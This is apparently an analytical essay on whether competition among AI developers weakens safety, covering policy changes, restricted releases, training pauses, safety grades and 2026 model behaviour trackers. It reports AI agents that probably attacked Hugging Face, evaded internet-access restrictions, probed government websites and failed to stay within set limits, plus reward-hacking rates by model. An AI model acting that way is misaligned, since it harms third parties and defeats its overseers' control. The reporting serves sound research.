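Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another reason for easing the restrictions. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because admitting it could force the company to take expensive precautions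 or pause.

The old commitment was also less firm than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its rules. The company had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

But if every company reasons this way, none of them will pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. These companies included both leaders and one that was trying to catch up.

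### Restricted releases and pauses in 2026

Anthropic soon did more than its new policy required. In early April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview, then its most powerful model, only to a handful of trusted organisations. Anthropic said it limited access because the model could expose security weaknesses to people who might exploit them. In its investor memo, OpenAI instead attributed the limited release to a shortage of compute at Anthropic.

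A chip shortage and a security risk are both plausible explanations. Mint reports that Anthropic had even ended support for outside AI agent platforms such as OpenClaw, so it would have struggled to serve a popular new model. A company that can't serve everyone also gives up less by being cautious. But the American government took the security risk seriously too. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, it blocked Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners by 12 June and lifted the ban on 30 June. The government had no reason to cover up a chip shortage, so its decision shows that the danger was credible, but not which consideration mattered more to Anthropic in April.

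OpenAI faced a similar restriction. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that it first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess the model, and released it to the public on 9 July. Such restrictions can slow both leaders without giving either the lead, although Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 that month, was outside the government's reach. The delays are not evidence that the companies would have held back voluntarily.

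#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in training were responses to accidents. On 20 July it found that its own AI agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It also kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August.

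On 20 September an agent in another training run got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. OpenAI then paused the remaining training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with software tools. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier attempts by OpenAI's agents to probe American government websites. Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

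Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level at the time, so these are the clearest cases of a company accepting delay in a close race. They are weaker evidence that a company would take precautions before anything went wrong. The delay was also fairly short. By early December, thezvi's *AI #197* described a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the latest frontier model.

Meta's delay of Muse AI is more surprising, because Meta was well behind and might have gained by rushing. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. The safety explanation is Meta's own account of its motives.

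#### From Amodei's essay to December

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is a small example of one company's caution spreading to another. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run, and both companies would benefit from a slowdown that kept them ahead.

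On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and leaves each company free to set its own pace.

thezvi reports that in the autumn Amodei wrote a second essay, with a five-part plan for legislation and further steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. OpenAI announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. It also published the perplexity over time of its base models, which are models that have not yet had their later training, and suggested using this measure to help pace the frontier. Perplexity is another way of expressing the error that scaling laws predict.

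A speed limit based only on perplexity would work poorly, because much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, which takes place after the base model is finished. A company could keep its base model unchanged and still make the final system much more capable.

The calls for a slower pace had not visibly reduced the number of new models by then. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models in the autumn. They might have released them sooner or with less testing without the calls, but outsiders cannot check this.

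### Safety grades and capability

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the best-known safety grades. It also helped to fund Han's research on AI races. In July, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. The table compares five of the companies' grades with their ECI scores on 1 September.

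| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | 162.5 | 161.7 | 155–157.5 | 155–157.5 | 155–157.5 |
| Place in the safety index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
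| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |

The two companies with the best models also have the best safety grades, the opposite of what one would expect if companies got ahead by neglecting safety. But capability explains little of the difference among the other companies' grades. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were within two and a half ECI points of one another, yet Google DeepMind received a C overall while xAI and DeepSeek failed.

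Meta and xAI were both behind, but in the July 2026 index Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. This suggests that falling behind does not always make a company less careful.

Earlier editions give a similar picture. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) describes the July 2025 results, published when OpenAI also led the ECI. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that by December the best performers had widened their lead over the rest in measured safety practices. During this period, many developers were catching up with the leaders in user ratings.

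The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, so their grades may miss some of their practices, both good and bad. Mistral, which came last, said the criteria did not suit its approach of releasing open models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that a good grade for disclosure or governance does not show how a model will behave or how well it will withstand attacks.

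#### Tests of the models themselves

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, began publishing independent tests of models' behaviour in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often models engaged in reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did it 4.1 percent of the time. The rates were 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

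OpenAI's result is encouraging after the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, although exploiting a loophole in a test is a different problem from ignoring limits on what a system may do. The comparison is also unfair to Google, because Flash is not its most capable line of models.

Google's models best resisted prompt injection, an attack that hides harmful instructions in material the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent of the time against an open model from Nvidia. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. A developer can therefore lead on one kind of safety and do badly on another.

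These results suggest that leaders' models are often safer than followers', but they don't show that leading makes a company more careful. Leaders have more money for safety work, and the skills that make a model more capable may also make it better at following instructions. Open-weight models have a further disadvantage, because their developers can't count on whoever runs them to add safeguards.

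Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces another index, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It also tests whether common tricks can get past those refusals. Like Gray Swan's tracker, the index began in December 2026, so neither can show how safety changed as the gaps between developers narrowed.

### What so few firms can show

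Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank in the same order on the July safety index and the September ECI. If the two rankings were unrelated, three companies would still be in the same order one time in six. Including more companies strengthens the evidence less than it otherwise would, because the scores of those further back are so close that measurement error could easily explain their order.

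It is also hard to say who was leading when a company made a particular decision. Anthropic was less than half an ECI point behind OpenAI when it rewrote its policy, well within the margin of error. Both companies may have had better models they had not released. A company that knows its unreleased models put it ahead may act like a leader even when it ranks second on public benchmarks.

Other influences changed at the same time as the companies' positions in the race. The attack on Hugging Face, government restrictions and the prospect of selling shares could all have affected how careful developers were. OpenAI paused in a very close race and Google was late with its documentation while it was ahead, so developers with a lead are not always more careful than those in close races. There are too few cases to estimate how much more careful a typical developer becomes with each extra month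 of lead.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. Competition between developers or states, which could lead them to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest severity score, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts saw a 16.6 percent chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before, and a 5 to 10 percent chance if practical safety measures were in place. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the estimate covers events much less extreme than human extinction. The survey recorded judgements about the danger of racing and did not measure how companies have behaved.

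Companies differ in wealth, culture and legal obligations, so comparing each company with itself over time would be a better test than comparing it with others. If developers published how long they tested each model and what they knew about their rivals at the time, researchers could see whether developers tested for less time when a rival drew close. Each company releases several models a year, so this would provide useful evidence within a few years if developers also reported the models they delayed or never released.
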